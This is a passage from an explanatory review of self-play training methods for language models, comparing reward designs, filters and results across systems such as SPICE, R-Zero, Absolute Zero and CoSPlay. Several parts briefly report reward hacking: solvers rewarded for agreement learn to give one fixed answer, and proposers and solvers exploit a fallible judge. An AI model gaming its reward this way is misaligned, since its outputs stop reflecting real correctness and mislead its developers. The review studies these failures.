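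The fixed question-writer gave the smaller model about four fifths of SPICE's gain, even though no agent benefited when the Reasoner failed. It gave the larger model less than half. Good questions from a stronger model therefore help a weak learner a lot, but developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to write the questions.

SPICE's questions got harder as the Reasoner improved. When Liu and colleagues gave an early Reasoner questions from later and later Challengers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they gave later Reasoners questions from an early Challenger, the rate rose from 55% to 85%. Training the Challenger also improved the Reasoner more than keeping the Challenger fixed.

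The most relevant evidence on rivalry comes from a comparison that changed only the Challenger's reward. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the final average was 44.9 with SPICE's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's, which favoured failure most. This is one model in one system, but it suggests that the benefit comes more from well-chosen difficulty than from opposition.

Even success rates around one half don't guarantee that tasks are useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on its task would change the solver in the same direction as training on a small set of reference tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. On theorem proving in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, it matched the difficulty-based method with 40% less computing time. The proposer's reward no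 longer depends directly on the solver's failures, but someone must choose the reference tasks.

The methods' own papers sometimes report larger gains than the SPICE comparison does. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The corresponding gains in the SPICE comparison work out to 4.7 and 2.1, though the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference.

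Zhao and colleagues found that Absolute Zero helped larger models more. Average scores in coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for the 14-billion one. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 after training, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. But Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on selected mathematics problems. As with SPIRAL, success seems to depend on abilities the model already has.

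Language Self-Play comes closest to comparing zero-sum and other rewards within one method. Kuba and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. GPT-4o chose between the trained and original models' answers. An unchanged model would win about a third of these comparisons, because a third would be ties and the rest would split evenly.

| Starting model | Before self-play | Zero-sum reward | With shared quality rating |
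|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on an existing set of instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

Sharing part of the reward did not reduce capability here, and helped when the model already had other training. The rating also corrects for the reward model's mistakes, so the improvement may come from better scoring rather than less conflict. Performance fell on some types of instruction, including ordinary chatbot requests.

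### When the generator stalls or drifts

A generator that sets its own problems can also corrupt its own training data. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base on a task like Absolute Zero's, where the solver predicts a program's output. They varied the rewards and switched a filter on or off. The filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

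The solver's reward depended either on whether its prediction matched the program's real output or on the share of its attempts that agreed with one another. The untrained model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outputs | Real outputs | 71% | 0.2% |
| Real outputs | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
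| Proposer's claimed outputs | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |

With the filter, a solver that never saw a correct answer learned almost as much as one that did. Training without the filter destroyed the ability under every reward. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. A solver rewarded for matching real outputs also failed, because the training set filled with programs that had no single correct output, such as those that depended on random ordering.

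Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every valid program has exactly one integer answer. Solvers checked against real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, while solvers rewarded for agreement still got much worse. An unambiguous language can therefore partly replace the filter.

Small leaks were hard to notice from test scores alone. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% with a 20% leak, but 0.4% with a 40% leak. Starting with a strict filter and loosening it later also failed, as a 5% leak introduced after 150 steps eventually lowered accuracy.

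Strict filtering kept training stable, but by the end less than 1% of the proposer's output was entering the training set. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. Letting bad programs through didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

R-Zero has had similar trouble. Liu and colleagues report that it gets worse after three or four rounds, as the share of its majority-vote answers that are correct falls from 79% to 63%. Their own system, SPICE, bases its questions on documents, which act as the outside source that Pu and colleagues recommend. In a separate test, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Documents let the questions draw on facts the model doesn't know, though the supply of questions still depends on people having written something worth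 asking about.

### Tasks that are harder to check

Most of this research uses mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. Some newer methods extend the approach to other tasks with reliable checks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes a practical optimisation problem with the equations and code that solve it, and the solver has to reconstruct the equations and code from a description in words. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses an external search engine to train models that look things up.

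*Explorer-Zero* (2026) sets long, multi-step tasks and discards any whose completion it can't verify, so the proposer earns nothing for them. This keeps the training data clean, but the model gets no practice on work that can't be checked automatically.

For open-ended questions, a model can act as judge. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Multi-Agent Evolve, which trains a proposer, solver and judge from the same underlying model. The judge estimates both the difficulty of a question and the quality of an answer. A judge can make mistakes that the proposer and solver learn to exploit. The reward model in Language Self-Play made this kind of mistake when it favoured Python.

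Another possibility is to have two sets of uncertain answers check each other, as *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does with programs and tests. The method works at test time, while a model is solving a particular problem. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't give the model lasting cooperative or competitive habits.

The model first writes 16 candidate programs and 16 tests, some of which are wrong, and runs every program on every test. Programs that pass more tests are more likely to be correct, and so are tests that more programs pass. Over as many as five rounds, the system then improves both sets:

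- It replaces programs that fail every test.
- It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass.
- It takes the test that most programs pass, but not all, and uses it to repair the programs that fail.
- It replaces tests that all or none of the programs pass, because those can't distinguish good programs from bad ones.

The last step follows the same logic as learnability, where a success rate of 0 or 1 gives no information. But no test is rewarded for making a program fail, so the programs and tests improve together without either gaining from the other's mistakes.

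With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoSPlay raised the share of coding problems solved by the chosen program from 22.1% to 33.2%, and the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. A model of the same size trained on 4,500 problems with known correct tests solved 32.9% without CoSPlay. The much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 improved only from 65.7% to 68.2%, on a smaller sample of problems. If a model is too weak for a problem, wrong programs can pass wrong tests, and passing more tests no longer indicates a better program.

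A developer could try to turn this into a training method by rewarding programs and tests for agreeing with each other. Rewarding agreement destroyed the solver's accuracy when Pu and colleagues removed their filter, so the method would need an independent check on what enters the training set.

### When the learner needs other players

A generator can write a puzzle in which the model must find a lie in a document, but the puzzle doesn't respond to the model. A negotiating partner can choose its lie after seeing what the model believes, and change its story when challenged. Learning to handle that takes practice with a partner that adapts. Fixed opponents are a poor substitute, because the models MARSHAL trained against them learned habits that failed in other games.

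A generator can include other players in the tasks it makes. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) describes an early example, a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. A program generated games with different goals and landscapes, some cooperative and some competitive. Before adding a game to training, the program tested the agent on it and rejected games that were too easy or in which the agent did no better than a simple comparison policy.

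Each player in XLand earned reward for each moment its own goal was met. Players competed when their goals conflicted, such as when one had to see the other and the other had to stay hidden. The final agents could play games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But because training mixed cooperative and competitive games throughout, XLand doesn't show how much the competitive ones contributed to the agents' capability. Its developers also used population-based training, so selection still compared agents even though the rewards did not.

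For negotiation, a developer could generate deals with varied values and partners, and adjust both so that the learner reaches a good deal about half the time. The developer could reward some partners for deceiving the learner, but reward the learner only for the value of its own deals. The learner would then face real attempts to exploit it without being rewarded for a partner's loss. The deals would have to allow gains for both sides, because when two players divide a fixed sum, rewarding the learner for its own share also rewards it for leaving the partner with less.
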